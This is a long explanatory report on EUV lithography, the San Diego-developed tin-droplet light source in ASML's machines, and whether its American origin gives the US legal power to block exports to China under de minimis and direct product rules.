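# The American-made light source in ASML's EUV machines and US influence over exports to China

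## What is an EUV machine, and who decides whether it can be sold to China?

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest patterns on the most advanced computer chips, including the processors that train and run AI systems. ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes them commercially. Cymer, a San Diego subsidiary that ASML has owned since 2013, develops and builds much of the machines' light source. A common claim is that the US government can decide whether the machines can be sold to China because the light source is American.

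Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, make a careful version of this argument in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). They name Cymer's products among the parts through which the United States could extend its export rules to lithography machines made by allies, but they call that step a last resort if diplomacy fails. A legal power that Washington might use one day is much weaker than a standing veto, and much of the disagreement about the light source comes from confusing the two.

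### How the machines print

A chip is a stack of patterned layers on a disc of silicon, the wafer. To print a layer, a lithography machine shines light through a mask that carries the pattern. The optics shrink the image and focus it onto the wafer's light-sensitive coating, and then, as ASML's *Lithography principles* explains, the machine shifts the wafer slightly and prints another copy. Etching turns the printed image into a physical structure, and the factory starts again on the next layer. Fedasiuk and Torres count more than 80 lithography steps in a modern "7 nm" logic chip, the kind of chip that computes rather than stores data. (A nanometre, or nm, is a millionth of a millimetre.)

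The smallest feature that a machine can print follows from a short formula, which ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA* sets out:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the size of that smallest feature. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 depends on the rest of the manufacturing process and has a physical lower limit of 0.25 for a single exposure.

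Before EUV, the best machines were DUV immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nm and are still common. A layer of water between the lens and the wafer gives them a numerical aperture of 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*; without the water, it could not exceed 1. With these numbers and k1 at its minimum, the formula gives a smallest feature size of about 36 nm. ASML's *Light & lasers* says the machines already print 38 nm features, so better lenses and processing could make features only slightly smaller. Any large reduction has to come from a shorter wavelength.

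EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, more than 14 times shorter than the 193 nm light used in advanced deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The printed features shrink by much less than that because EUV optics have a much lower numerical aperture. It is 0.33 in the standard EUV machine and 0.55 in the newest type, "High NA". eTesters' *EUV Lithography Systems*, a directory page that copies ASML's product text, lists resolutions of 13 nm for the standard machine and 8 nm for High NA.

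| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Floor from the formula (k1 = 0.25) | Resolution ASML quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm | 38 nm |
| EUV, standard | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm | 13 nm |
| EUV, High NA | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm | 8 nm |

The standard EUV machine prints features about a third the size of the smallest that a DUV immersion machine can print in one exposure. Because most materials, including glass lenses, absorb EUV light, ASML uses mirrors inside a vacuum chamber. Each mirror has more than 100 layers of material and a surface smooth to less than the thickness of an atom. The machine makes its light by firing laser pulses at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, whereas a DUV immersion machine gets its light directly from a gas laser. An EUV machine is about the size of a school bus, weighs about 180 tonnes and costs between $150 million and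 $400 million.

### Why AI chips need it

Chipmakers can print below 38 nm with a DUV immersion machine by splitting one layer's pattern over two, three or four exposures, which is called multi-patterning. Each extra exposure takes machine time, adds process steps and must line up with the last to within a few nanometres, so more chips come out faulty. An EUV machine can often print the same layer in one exposure. The saving is large for AI processors, which need as many transistors as a manufacturer can fit on them.

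TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips other firms design, uses EUV machines to produce processors for Nvidia and Apple, as TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) notes. It also needs the older DUV machines, which print most of the layers even in advanced chips. Chipmakers use EUV only for the few layers that are hardest to print.

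SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, operates no EUV machines, but in 2022 it sold 7 nm chips made with DUV immersion machines and multi-patterning. (Labels such as "7 nm" and "3 nm" name generations of chip technology and no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip, which is why a machine with a resolution of 13 nm can make a "3 nm" chip.) EUV is the economical way to make modern AI chips, but the older generations of them can be made without it.

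### The Dutch licence

ASML ships its EUV machines from the Netherlands, so it first needs Dutch permission to export one to China. The licensing rules start with the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which a group of states, including the United States and the Netherlands, agree on a common list of sensitive civilian and military goods. Members promise to require an export licence for everything on the list, but each member decides whether to grant it. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a 2023 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, quotes the founding documents, which make each decision "the sole responsibility of each Participating State".

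The European Union copies the Wassenaar list into Annex I of its regulation on dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with possible military uses. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that Article 3 of the regulation requires authorisation to export any Annex I item from the EU. The Dutch government, not the EU, decides whether to grant ASML a licence.

A lithography machine needs a licence if it meets either of two tests in entry 3B001.f. The text, reproduced on the legal site EurLexa, covers scanners with a light source "shorter than 193 nm" and scanners with a "minimum resolvable feature size" of 45 nm or less. An EUV machine easily meets the first test, but a DUV immersion machine does not because its light is exactly 193 nm.

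The second test doesn't cover the DUV immersion machine, even though it prints at 38 nm, because the entry calculates feature size as the wavelength times a fixed factor of 0.35, divided by the numerical aperture. For a DUV immersion machine, that is 193 × 0.35 / 1.35, or 50 nm, which is above the limit. CSIS points out that the calculation also doesn't account for multi-patterning. The international list therefore didn't cover the machines SMIC used to make its 7 nm chips.

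Every member must agree to changes to that list, and Russia, a member, has made clear that it will veto them. Governments that wanted to control DUV immersion machines therefore had to do it some other way. The Netherlands began restricting some of them under its own rules in 2023. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) describes a Dutch national list that covers lithography, deposition, etching and measuring equipment. In November 2025 the EU added some of these Dutch controls to Annex I. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains that this update went beyond what the international regimes could agree on unanimously.

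The new controls sit in a separate entry, 3B501. Its first version repeated the words about light sources with wavelengths shorter than 193 nm. A correction in February 2026 deleted them (Official Journal of the European Union, *Corrección de errores del Reglamento Delegado (UE) 2025/2003 de la Comisión*, 2026), which suggests that complete EUV machines stay under the old entry. A further update took effect on 20 November 2026. It added more equipment for EUV lithography and EUV masks, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the trade-software firm AEB. EUV machines already needed a Dutch licence before the first of these changes, and none of the changes altered that.

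The Dutch government stopped granting licences to export EUV machines to China, according to CSIS. Fedasiuk and Torres write, less precisely, that it has "banned" these exports since 2019. Dutch ministers could start granting licences again without amending any law, and CSIS notes that the Netherlands might never publish a change in how it reviews applications. If Washington wants the refusals to continue, it therefore has to keep securing Dutch support.

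### The American licence

The United States controls exports of dual-use goods through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The regulations ordinarily apply to goods leaving the United States, such as a light source module shipped from San Diego to Veldhoven. Unusually, they can also apply to goods that a foreign company makes abroad and ships from one foreign country to another.

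They do this mainly through two rules. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product falls under US law if controlled US content (American parts, software or technology that would themselves need a licence for the destination) exceeds a set share of its value, usually 25% for China. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign product can fall under US law because somebody used American technology, software or tools to make it or its parts. Because the de minimis rule is based on price, a part can be indispensable to a machine and still be too cheap to bring the machine under US law. An EUV machine's need for its light source is therefore not enough by itself to exceed the threshold.

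ASML tells investors in its *Strategic report* for 2025 that it needs export licences for EUV machines, certain DUV immersion machines and some other products "under Dutch, US and other applicable laws". This is good evidence that ASML takes American licensing seriously, but it does little to support the claim about the light source, because ASML doesn't specify which law applies to which machine, or why. The report also describes an American restriction that doesn't depend on a machine's parts. It limits the support that US citizens and other "US persons" can give to equipment bound for advanced chip factories in China, even if the equipment isn't American.

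Where both Dutch and US law apply, ASML needs a licence from each government, so either can block a sale. A US refusal changes the outcome only if the Dutch government would have granted a licence.

### Three kinds of American influence

"Washington can block the sale" may mean any of three things, and they rest on different facts.

Legal reach is the power to require an American licence for a machine that ASML makes and ships abroad. If the United States has this power over EUV machines, ASML would break US law by delivering one to Shanghai without permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), even if it had a Dutch licence. Whether the United States has it depends on the wording of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and on what is inside the machine.

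In a supply cut-off, American officials would stop US-made parts from reaching ASML or its customers, so that ASML could not finish a machine or keep one running. They would not need a rule about foreign products, because the parts come from the United States, but the cut-off would work only if ASML had no other source for them. It would also be hard to limit to China, because an EUV machine for Taiwan depends on the same San Diego factory as one for China would.

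The third is diplomatic pressure, in which the US government tries to persuade the Dutch government to refuse a licence under Dutch law. The origin of the light source may not matter here, because the US could press just as hard if Cymer were a German company. So if a sale fails after American lobbying, that does not show that the American parts had anything to do with it.

In practice, American officials and legislators combine diplomatic pressure with the threat of applying US law to foreign equipment. The MATCH Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match US restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. After that, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to the allies' equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The bill would mainly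 affect DUV immersion machines, since EUV machines are already unavailable to Chinese buyers.

The Dutch government has cooperated with Washington while objecting to the bill. In June the foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led pact on chip and AI supply chains, in the same week that the Dutch were lobbying Washington against the bill, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026). On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to", according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026), which also reports on the cabinet's preparations in case the bill passes. The bill's supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress is expected to take up in December.

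### The position in December 2026

ASML says that it has never shipped an EUV machine to China. The Dutch government has not licensed one for export there since 2019.

Some American officials suspect that China may have obtained an EUV machine. In June 2026, DutchNews.nl (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's executives that one might be operating in China. In its denial to Reuters, ASML said it had also shipped China no component, module or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". Officials told Bloomberg that they had information about exports of associated equipment, including systems for transporting EUV machines, but would not disclose it. Tom's Hardware noted that the US government had published no evidence of a complete machine operating in China. ASML has an obvious interest in the denial, but it builds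 few of these machines, and 180 tonnes of equipment is hard to lose track of.

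## How does the light source work, and which parts of it are American?

ASML makes 13.5 nm light by heating tin with a laser until the atoms lose many of their electrons and the resulting plasma glows. No lamp can produce this light for chipmaking, and lasers cannot produce it directly. *Light sources for EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, Brown and La Fontaine, 2017) divides the equipment into a powerful carbon dioxide laser, the optics that carry and aim its beam, and a vacuum vessel in which the beam hits the tin. Only part of this equipment is American. The laser and the mirror that collects the light inside the vessel are German. The best-documented American work is the design of the source and the equipment that supplies the tin.

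### From tin droplet to EUV light

Inside the vessel, a droplet generator forces molten tin through a nozzle in a stream of tiny drops. The latest commercial sources produce 60,000 droplets a second, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*, more than the usual figure of 50,000. A new droplet arrives about every 17 millionths of a second, and the laser has to hit each one twice in flight.

The first shot, the pre-pulse, is fairly weak. It turns some of the tin on the near side of the droplet into plasma, which expands and pushes on the surface hard enough to flatten the droplet into a thin disc, or "pancake". According to *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* (2026), the pre-pulse makes the tin a better target for the next shot by removing the sharp jump in density at the droplet's edge. A badly shaped target also leaves more tin debris in the vessel.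 *A radiation two-phase flow model for simulating plasma-liquid interactions* (2026) reports that the tin sheets in most advanced sources often curve in the opposite direction to the one theorists predicted.

The second shot, the main pulse, carries much more energy and turns the pancake into plasma almost instantly. It knocks up to 13 electrons off a tin atom, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*. The plasma is about 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun and radiates over a broad spectrum, only part of which is 13.5 nm light. A collector mirror, shaped like the inside of a headlight, gathers the radiation, filters out some of the unwanted wavelengths and directs the light into the scanner.

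### How much light comes out

More EUV power shortens exposures, so the machine can process more wafers an hour. ASML's first prototype, in 2010, had a source of one watt. In 2018 the company reached 250 watts, enough for 125 wafers an hour, and chipmakers could start volume production. The strongest source in industrial use now delivers 600 watts, in High NA machines, according to *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026).

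ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt source in April 2025. According to heise online's *EUV Lithography*, the technology should be ready for mass production by 2030, when a machine should expose about 330 wafers an hour. The standard EUV machine that ASML shipped in 2025 exposes 220.

Most of the improvement comes from using more tin droplets per second. The 1,000-watt source uses 100,000 droplets a second and gets 10 millijoules of EUV light from each, the same as a 600-watt source running at 60,000 droplets a second. ASML also made the laser more powerful, since the laser has more droplets to hit, and changed how it shapes the tin. Evertiq (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that the laser now shapes each droplet with two bursts instead of one. With the main pulse, that makes three shots per droplet, or 300,000 a second, the number in heise online's headline.

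Only a small part of the laser's energy ends up as usable light. Physicists call that part the conversion efficiency: the share of the laser energy that comes out as EUV light in the narrow band of wavelengths that the mirrors can use. *40% boost in extreme ultraviolet conversion efficiency* (2026) treats it as the product of three fractions:

- the share of the laser light that the tin absorbs
- the share of the absorbed energy that the plasma radiates
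- the share of that radiation that falls in the useful band

ASML's account of the 1,000-watt source does not give its conversion efficiency. Research papers usually put sources of this type at about 5 or 6%. At 6%, a 600-watt source needs more than 10 kilowatts of laser light on the tin, because the collector misses some of the EUV light and absorbs some of the rest. The laser also uses far more electrical power than it emits as light.

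Researchers are still finding large gains in the laboratory. The 40% in that paper's title came from hitting tin with two laser beams at once. Their wavelength was 2 micrometres, about a fifth of a carbon dioxide laser's. But the target was a flat piece of tin, which only approximates the pancake, and the laser fired 1,000 times a second, far slower than a factory source.

### Which parts come from San Diego

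Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* names two key suppliers for the source, Trumpf for the laser and Cymer for the "EUV light source". Trumpf is a German engineering company based in Ditzingen, near Stuttgart. Its laser system uses a small laser to produce the pulses and a chain of amplifiers to strengthen them.

The collector mirror is German as well. ASML lists Carl Zeiss SMT, the chipmaking-optics arm of Germany's Zeiss, as its sole supplier of "lenses, mirrors, illuminators, collectors and other critical optical components". This is easy to miss on a supplier map because the collector sits inside the source, while Zeiss usually appears only beside the scanner's optics.

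That leaves the droplet generator, the equipment around it and the vessel. The evidence that these are American varies in strength, but it is good for research and design. ASML's *San Diego at a glance* quotes Jayson Stewart, who heads research there, as saying that the site has "end-to-end ownership of the product", from the research to a factory that builds the components. ASML made Bob Rollinger, who is based in San Diego, a Fellow in 2024 for his work on the droplet generator, and credits him with a part in its research, design, engineering and manufacturing.

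There is less evidence about manufacturing. ASML's *Manufacturing jobs in the US* says that more than 300 people in San Diego make "EUV Inline Refill Modules and Cymer DUV light sources". ASML doesn't explain the refill module, but the name suggests a unit that refills the droplet generator with tin while the source runs. The page mentions no other EUV product from San Diego, but it is a recruitment page and may leave things out, and Stewart's description of the factory is broader. Neither page says where ASML assembles the vessel. ASML's own descriptions therefore support the claim that San Diego leads the development of the source and makes some of its modules. The common statement that Cymer "builds the light source" there goes further than those descriptions.

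Writers on export controls still use "Cymer" for both ASML's DUV light source business and its EUV work in San Diego. ASML's *Cymer* describes Cymer as an independently operated DUV light source business within the group, so the EUV work now goes under ASML's own name. The two have common roots. *Light sources for EUV lithography* (2017) lists some of the engineers who wrote it as employees of Cymer at 17075 Thornmint Court, now the address of ASML San Diego. The distinction matters little here because ASML owns both businesses and US law applies to anything either ships from California.

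The laser is German hardware, but engineers in California helped to make it work with the tin. In an interview that Trumpf published, a member of the San Diego team describes the Seed Isolation Module, which makes the laser beam more stable. The partners took the module from prototype to industrial product in nine months, and Trumpf sent it from Germany to San Diego for testing.

### What else in the machine is American

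ASML's other large American factory is in Wilton, Connecticut. Its staff assemble and test the reticle handler, which loads the mask (also called the reticle), and the reticle stage, which moves the mask at very high acceleration during the exposure. Wilton also makes some optical parts. More than 1,300 people work in manufacturing there, over four times as many as in San Diego, so the light source may not be the largest American contribution to the machine. The comparison is rough, since both sites also make parts for DUV machines.

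| Part | Maker | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Drive laser | Trumpf | Germany |
| Droplet generator | ASML | Research and design in San Diego, with at least some of the manufacturing |
| Tin refill module | ASML | San Diego |
| Source vessel | ASML | Development in San Diego; place of assembly not public |
| Collector mirror | Zeiss | Germany |
| Illuminator and projection optics | Zeiss | Germany |
| Reticle stage and handler | ASML | Wilton, Connecticut |
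| Wafer stage and handler | VDL | Netherlands |

San Diego and Wilton are two of the nine places where ASML manufactures. The others are in the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. ASML buys about 80% of what goes into its products from outside suppliers. About 900 companies, some of them American, supply it with parts and modules. A list of the main modules and their makers does not show how much American hardware, such as electronics, sensors and valves, is inside the modules that Dutch or German companies assemble.

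Zeiss has the strongest hold on production of any supplier. It builds the optical columns only in Oberkochen and Wetzlar (James 2026, *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*), and its capacity limits how many machines ASML can make. ASML tells investors that if Zeiss stopped supplying optics for a prolonged period, "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct business". Yet Germany has no veto over exports, so being indispensable is not enough to give a country one.

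### Why some of the work is in the United States

In 1997, before there was an EUV machine to sell, a group of chipmakers led by Intel started paying three US national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, Lawrence Berkeley and Sandia, to develop EUV lithography. The laboratories built a test machine that, like ASML's machines, made its light with a laser plasma, but it used xenon instead of tin. Because the laboratories belonged to the Energy Department, a foreign company needed the US government's consent to take part.

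ASML obtained that consent in 1999. According to trade-press reports at the time, it promised in return to set up a research centre and a factory in the United States, and to use American suppliers for 55% of the components in the EUV machines it sold there. The figure is a poor guide to what is in an EUV machine today, because ASML made the promise more than ten years before its first prototype. The promise also covered only machines for American customers, so even if ASML kept it in full, the figure would not show how much of a machine for China is American.

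The programme helps explain ASML's access to American research, but ASML acquired its two large American factories mainly through takeovers. The Wilton factory had belonged to Silicon Valley Group, an American lithography company that ASML bought in 2001. The San Diego factory came from Cymer, a company founded in 1986 to develop light sources for chipmaking. Cymer already made lasers for older scanners when it shipped ASML the first complete laser-plasma EUV source, as Laser Focus World's *Cymer and ASML ship first EUV source that could extend Moore's law* (2009) reported. ASML bought Cymer in 2013 to speed up the development of EUV.

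### What the parts cost

ASML does not publish the cost of each part of an EUV machine or the American share of the total. This is the most important gap in the public record, because the de minimis rule is based on the American share of a machine's value.

The best clue is the sales of Trumpf, which makes the German laser. Its EUV division, which works with ASML, had sales of €724 million in the financial year that ended in June 2025, down from €943 million the year before, according to Machinery Market. Tom's Hardware puts ASML's 2025 revenue from EUV machines at €11.6 billion. The Trumpf division's sales were about 6% of that, or 8% using the previous year's sales.

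This estimate is rough because the two companies' financial years overlap by only six months, and Trumpf delivers its lasers some time before ASML books the sale of a finished machine. Trumpf's figure may also include spare parts and upgrades for machines already in use, which would make the laser's share of a new machine lower. The share could also be higher, because Trumpf reported noticeable growth in its EUV business in the following financial year, half of which falls in 2025. A standard EUV machine costs €170–200 million, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*, so a share of 6 to 8% would make the laser worth about €10–16 million.

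Nobody can do the same calculation for San Diego, because the droplet generators and refill modules move from one part of ASML to another and no outside buyer pays for them, whereas Trumpf sells its lasers to ASML and reports the revenue. ASML says that it incurs its overall cost of sales "predominantly in euros", with portions in US and Taiwanese dollars. That is consistent with a modest American share, but it covers every product and service that ASML sells, and a supplier that bills in euros may still use American components.

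The source cannot make EUV light without the laser, but the laser probably accounts for less than a tenth of what the customer pays. The droplet generator is just as necessary and much smaller.

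## Did the American light source put the machine under US export law?

The light source probably did not put the machine under US export law in 2018 and 2019, when the US government was trying to stop ASML from selling an EUV machine to SMIC. *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, a Reuters report (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 2020), quotes a source as saying that the Commerce Department audited the machine and found its American content was below the 25% needed for US law to apply. This is thin evidence by itself, but the rule is public, and its arithmetic makes the result plausible.

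US law covered some of the machine's parts, whether or not it covered the whole machine. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to all goods of US origin, "wherever located", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Subject to the EAR* (2019). A tin refill module made in San Diego therefore stays under US law when it is stored in Veldhoven, and ASML has to check American rules before sending it to China as a spare part. Once ASML builds the module into a scanner, the scanner is a foreign product, and the de minimis rule determines whether its American content brings the whole machine under US law.

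### How to calculate the American share

The threshold for China was 25%. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis U.S. content* also lists a 10% threshold, which in practice applied to a few countries such as Iran and North Korea. The American share had to exceed the threshold, so a machine at exactly 25% was outside US law.

For a few kinds of goods, any amount of controlled American content was enough to bring a foreign-made product under US export law. These goods included certain fast computers, as well as products that contained American military or satellite parts and were bound for countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. Lithography machines were added only later, starting with some DUV models in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

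The calculation itself is one division:

American share = fair market value of controlled US content / fair market value of the finished machine × 100

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for De Minimis Rules* explain what to include in each figure. The Bureau did not amend them between February 2013 and March 2022, so the same method applied throughout the dispute over SMIC.

Much American hardware doesn't count towards a machine's American share. The exporter looks up each American part in the US control list and checks whether it would need a licence to be shipped to China by itself. If it wouldn't, its value counts as zero, even if the machine cannot run without it. This check uses the rules for the country and ignores the rules for particular buyers, so putting SMIC on a US blacklist would not have raised the American share of a machine that SMIC had ordered.

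A part must also be "incorporated" in the machine, meaning that it is essential to how the machine works, customarily comes with it and leaves the country with it. The light source easily meets all three conditions.

Most American-made modules of the source probably count as controlled because of two words in the control list. Entry 3B001 covers chipmaking equipment, including lithography machines, and also components "specially designed" for that equipment. Those components need a licence for China. Section 772.1 of the regulations defines the term in two stages. The first catches nearly every component made for use in a listed machine. The second releases some of them again:

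- ordinary fasteners, such as screws and bolts
- parts equivalent to ones already used in uncontrolled products
- parts developed for general use, if documents from the time prove it

A droplet generator for an EUV source has no obvious other use, so it almost certainly stays controlled. Loose bolts don't count as controlled content. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) counts 40,000 bolts among an EUV machine's 100,000 parts. Pumps, sensors and circuit boards are harder to classify because the answer can depend on why the supplier designed them. The exporter classifies each part in the form it arrived in. If a complete droplet generator arrives from San Diego, its whole price counts, including the bolts inside it.

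The guidelines exclude technology and source code used to design or produce the machine from the American share. Decades of research in California therefore add to that share only by making the American hardware more valuable.

### Why ASML's internal prices matter

The value of an American part is its fair market price in the country where the finished product is made, here the Netherlands. For a part from an independent supplier, this is usually what ASML paid. But ASML can set the price of parts from its own San Diego factory, and a low price would make the American share look smaller.

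If two affiliated companies trade below the market price, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires the exporter to use the price that an unrelated customer would pay. ASML said in 2012 that Cymer would keep supplying DUV and EUV sources to all customers "on an arm's length basis", according to CDRinfo's *ASML to Buy Cymer to Accelerate Development Of EUV Technology*. An arm's-length price is one that two independent companies would agree on.

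EUV sources no longer have an unrelated customer whose price could be used for comparison. In that case, the guidelines allow other reliable methods, such as using the prices of comparable products or the costs of production and distribution, which can give quite different results. The exporter does the calculation and chooses the method, which must be consistent with its normal business practice.

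### Why the German laser does not count

Trumpf's drive laser is a German product, so its price counts toward the machine's value but not its American content. The more the laser costs, the lower the American share. The San Diego engineers' contribution to the laser was design work, which the calculation leaves out.

American parts inside German or Dutch modules can still count if they would need a licence for China. *US officials 'pressed' Dutch government over ASML sales to China* (2020), an article on the trade site optics.org, mentions that the EUV machine contains diamond optics from II-VI, a Pennsylvania company now called Coherent. These could count, depending on where II-VI made them and how the control list classifies them.

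The source's vacuum vessel may not count as American either, because VerWey lists its supplier as VDL, a Dutch company. If that is right, the American hardware in the light source is mostly the equipment that supplies the tin, and the American share depends heavily on the modules from Connecticut.

### A hypothetical example

Alper and colleagues give the price of the machine meant for China as $150 million, so the 25% threshold is $37.5 million. If the controlled American modules from San Diego and Wilton had a combined fair market value of $20 million (an invented figure), the American share would be 13.3%, and ASML would not need a US licence under the de minimis rule. With a 10% threshold, the limit would be $15 million, and the same machine would fall under US law.

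The table adds two variations. In one, ASML values the modules at a production cost of $12 million, also an invented figure. The other wrongly includes the German laser as American content. Trumpf's sales suggest the laser makes up about 6 to 8% of the price, or $9–12 million here.

| Hypothetical content counted as American | Value | Share of $150 million | Over 25%? | Over 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
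| Controlled modules at market price | $20 million | 13.3% | No | Yes |
| The same modules at production cost | $12 million | 8% | No | No |
| Modules at market price plus the German laser | $29–32 million | 19–21% | No | Yes |

In this example, the valuation method would decide the outcome under a 10% rule but not under the 25% rule. Counting the laser by mistake would not take the machine over 25% either.

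The controlled American modules would have to be worth at least three times as much as the laser to reach $37.5 million. That is possible, because the Wilton factory also makes complicated equipment. But the machine's price also has to cover Zeiss's optics, the Dutch modules, final assembly and ASML's profit.

### The Commerce Department's audit

Two people told Alper and colleagues that the Commerce Department had audited the EUV machine, but only one of them said it had not met the 25% threshold. Their report does not give the percentage, the date of the audit or the parts that officials counted, so the figure could have been just below 25% or far below it. The audit covered the machine ASML was selling at the time, and later models have different sources and optics.

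Later accounts tend to make the finding sound more certain than it was. A day after the Reuters report, *US officials 'pressed' Dutch government over ASML sales to China* repeated the finding and cited Reuters, but didn't mention that the finding came from one person.

There are still good reasons to believe the machine was below the threshold. The rough cost figures support this, and so does what American officials did next, which was to look for a way to block the sale outright and then lobby the Dutch government. Alper and colleagues write that the administration had "no way to block the sale directly". If the machine had been over the threshold, the Commerce Department could have required a licence and refused it, which would have been quicker and more certain than persuading an ally.

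The other route to US jurisdiction, the foreign direct product rule, already existed in a narrow form. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The Commerce Department Modifies “Direct Product Rule” to Restrict Transfers* explains that it covered foreign goods bound for certain countries, including China, if they were made from US technology under national security controls. Unlike the de minimis rule, it did not depend on price.

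An EUV machine for China was the right sort of product for this rule, but it was hard to call it a "direct" product of American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined a direct product as the "immediate product" of using the technology. American know-how from San Diego directly produces a droplet generator, which ASML then combines with a great deal of Dutch and German engineering to make a scanner. One could argue that ASML also used controlled American technology to make the scanner itself. There is no public record of the department making this argument, and Reuters' account suggests that officials did not think they had a usable one.

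### The plan to lower the threshold

In late November 2019, a few months after ASML's Dutch licence for the sale had expired, news reports said the Commerce Department was considering widening both rules. The Japan Times (2019) reported that officials were frustrated because blacklisting Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, had failed to cut off its foreign supplies. In January, Alper and colleagues described the ASML audit and added that the department was considering a lower threshold "in some cases". Taken together with the audit, this looks like a plan to bring the EUV machine under US export rules.

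The draft would have cut the threshold to 10% only for exports to Huawei, according to Reuters' *New U.S. curb on Huawei in limbo amid pushback from Pentagon* (2020). It would also have extended the rule to ordinary goods such as non-sensitive chips. In the hypothetical example, a machine with a 13.3% American share would have needed a US licence if Huawei had bought it, but not if SMIC had.

The Commerce Department sent the draft to the White House budget office for review by other agencies. The Defense Department objected that it would hurt American businesses, and in January 2020 the Commerce Department withdrew it. The Defense Department later dropped its opposition (FreightWaves, *Defense Department ends opposition to proposed Huawei export restriction*). By February the proposal was back in its final review.

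President Trump then opposed the change to the threshold. SEMI (2020), the trade association of the chip equipment industry, quotes a tweet of 18 February in which he complained about "the always used National Security excuse" for making American products hard to buy. According to Morrison Foerster, the change seems to have been shelved. On 15 May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a new direct product rule for Huawei instead.

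SEMI had warned that the proposals would lead foreign companies to design American parts out of their products. This can be easy when a machine is close to the threshold. In the example, with a 10% threshold, ASML would have to replace only $5 million of the $20 million in American modules to take the machine back outside US law. It could keep the droplet generator and first replace whatever was easiest to buy or build elsewhere.

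### Did Washington get a veto when ASML bought Cymer?

No public document on ASML's purchase of Cymer, or on its use of technology from the national laboratories, contains a lasting US veto over exports. Another common argument, which does not depend on the arithmetic, is that the US government got such a veto in return for allowing one of these deals.

ASML's purchase of Cymer needed approval from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that reviews foreign takeovers for national security risks and can attach conditions to them. CFIUS approved the purchase on 3 January 2013, according to MLex's *SEC Filing* (2013), and ASML (2013) announced in April that the Justice Department had cleared it under competition law. ASML mentioned no export conditions in that announcement. It did publicly commit to running Cymer as an independent business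 unit for sales and service.

CFIUS keeps its agreements with companies confidential, so an export condition could exist without outsiders knowing. But ASML did disclose conditions on an earlier deal, its 2001 purchase of Silicon Valley Group. CFIUS was worried about Tinsley Laboratories, a small Silicon Valley Group subsidiary that polished lenses. According to ASML's *ASM Lithography and Silicon Valley Group receive CFIUS approval to proceed* (2001), the company agreed to try in good faith to sell Tinsley, or run it under restrictions set by CFIUS. ASML completed the sale that December (ASML, 2001).

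ASML told investors about the conditions even though Tinsley brought in only about 2% of Silicon Valley Group's revenue. An American veto over ASML's most important product would matter far more to investors. ASML mentioned no such veto in 2013, which is some evidence, though not proof, that none existed.

### Did the laboratory licences contain one?

The other version of the argument concerns patents and know-how. A licence to use a patent does not put the finished product under the EAR. One commenter in the online discussion *Dutch Align with US Export Controls on Some ASML Chip Tools* (2025) assumed that it does, writing that ASML licenses EUV technology from the US government and "therefore" follows US export law. A government could, however, write export restrictions into the licence as contract terms.

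According to VerWey, Intel and its partners funded the laboratories' research in return for the rights to the resulting inventions. The Energy Department kept a right to use the inventions for defence without paying royalties. A clause on "net U.S. benefit" required members to use the technology to support American manufacturing. None of the terms VerWey describes deals with where ASML may sell a finished machine.

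The US government did have power over who could get the technology. It stopped the consortium from licensing the technology to Japanese lithography companies, which helped leave ASML without a strong competitor. This is the closest thing in the record to the claimed veto, but it covered only who could join the programme and build machines. The consortium, which closed in 2004, also had commercial aims. In 1997 the Commerce Department presented EUV as an opportunity for the United States "to regain leadership in international markets".

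Wikipedia's article *ASML Holding* states that Congress must approve licensing under the research agreement. Even if that is right, the requirement applies to licences for the technology, and SMIC did not need a technology licence for the machine it wanted to buy.

ASML's 1999 promise to buy 55% of components from American suppliers is sometimes taken as evidence, but it does not show that a machine for China would exceed the 25% threshold, even if the promise covered machines sold outside the United States, a limit VerWey does not mention. The rule counts the value of American components that would need a licence for China. The promise did not specify that value, and many American components would not need a licence. If Reuters' source was right, the audit measured the value the rule counts and found it was less than 25%.

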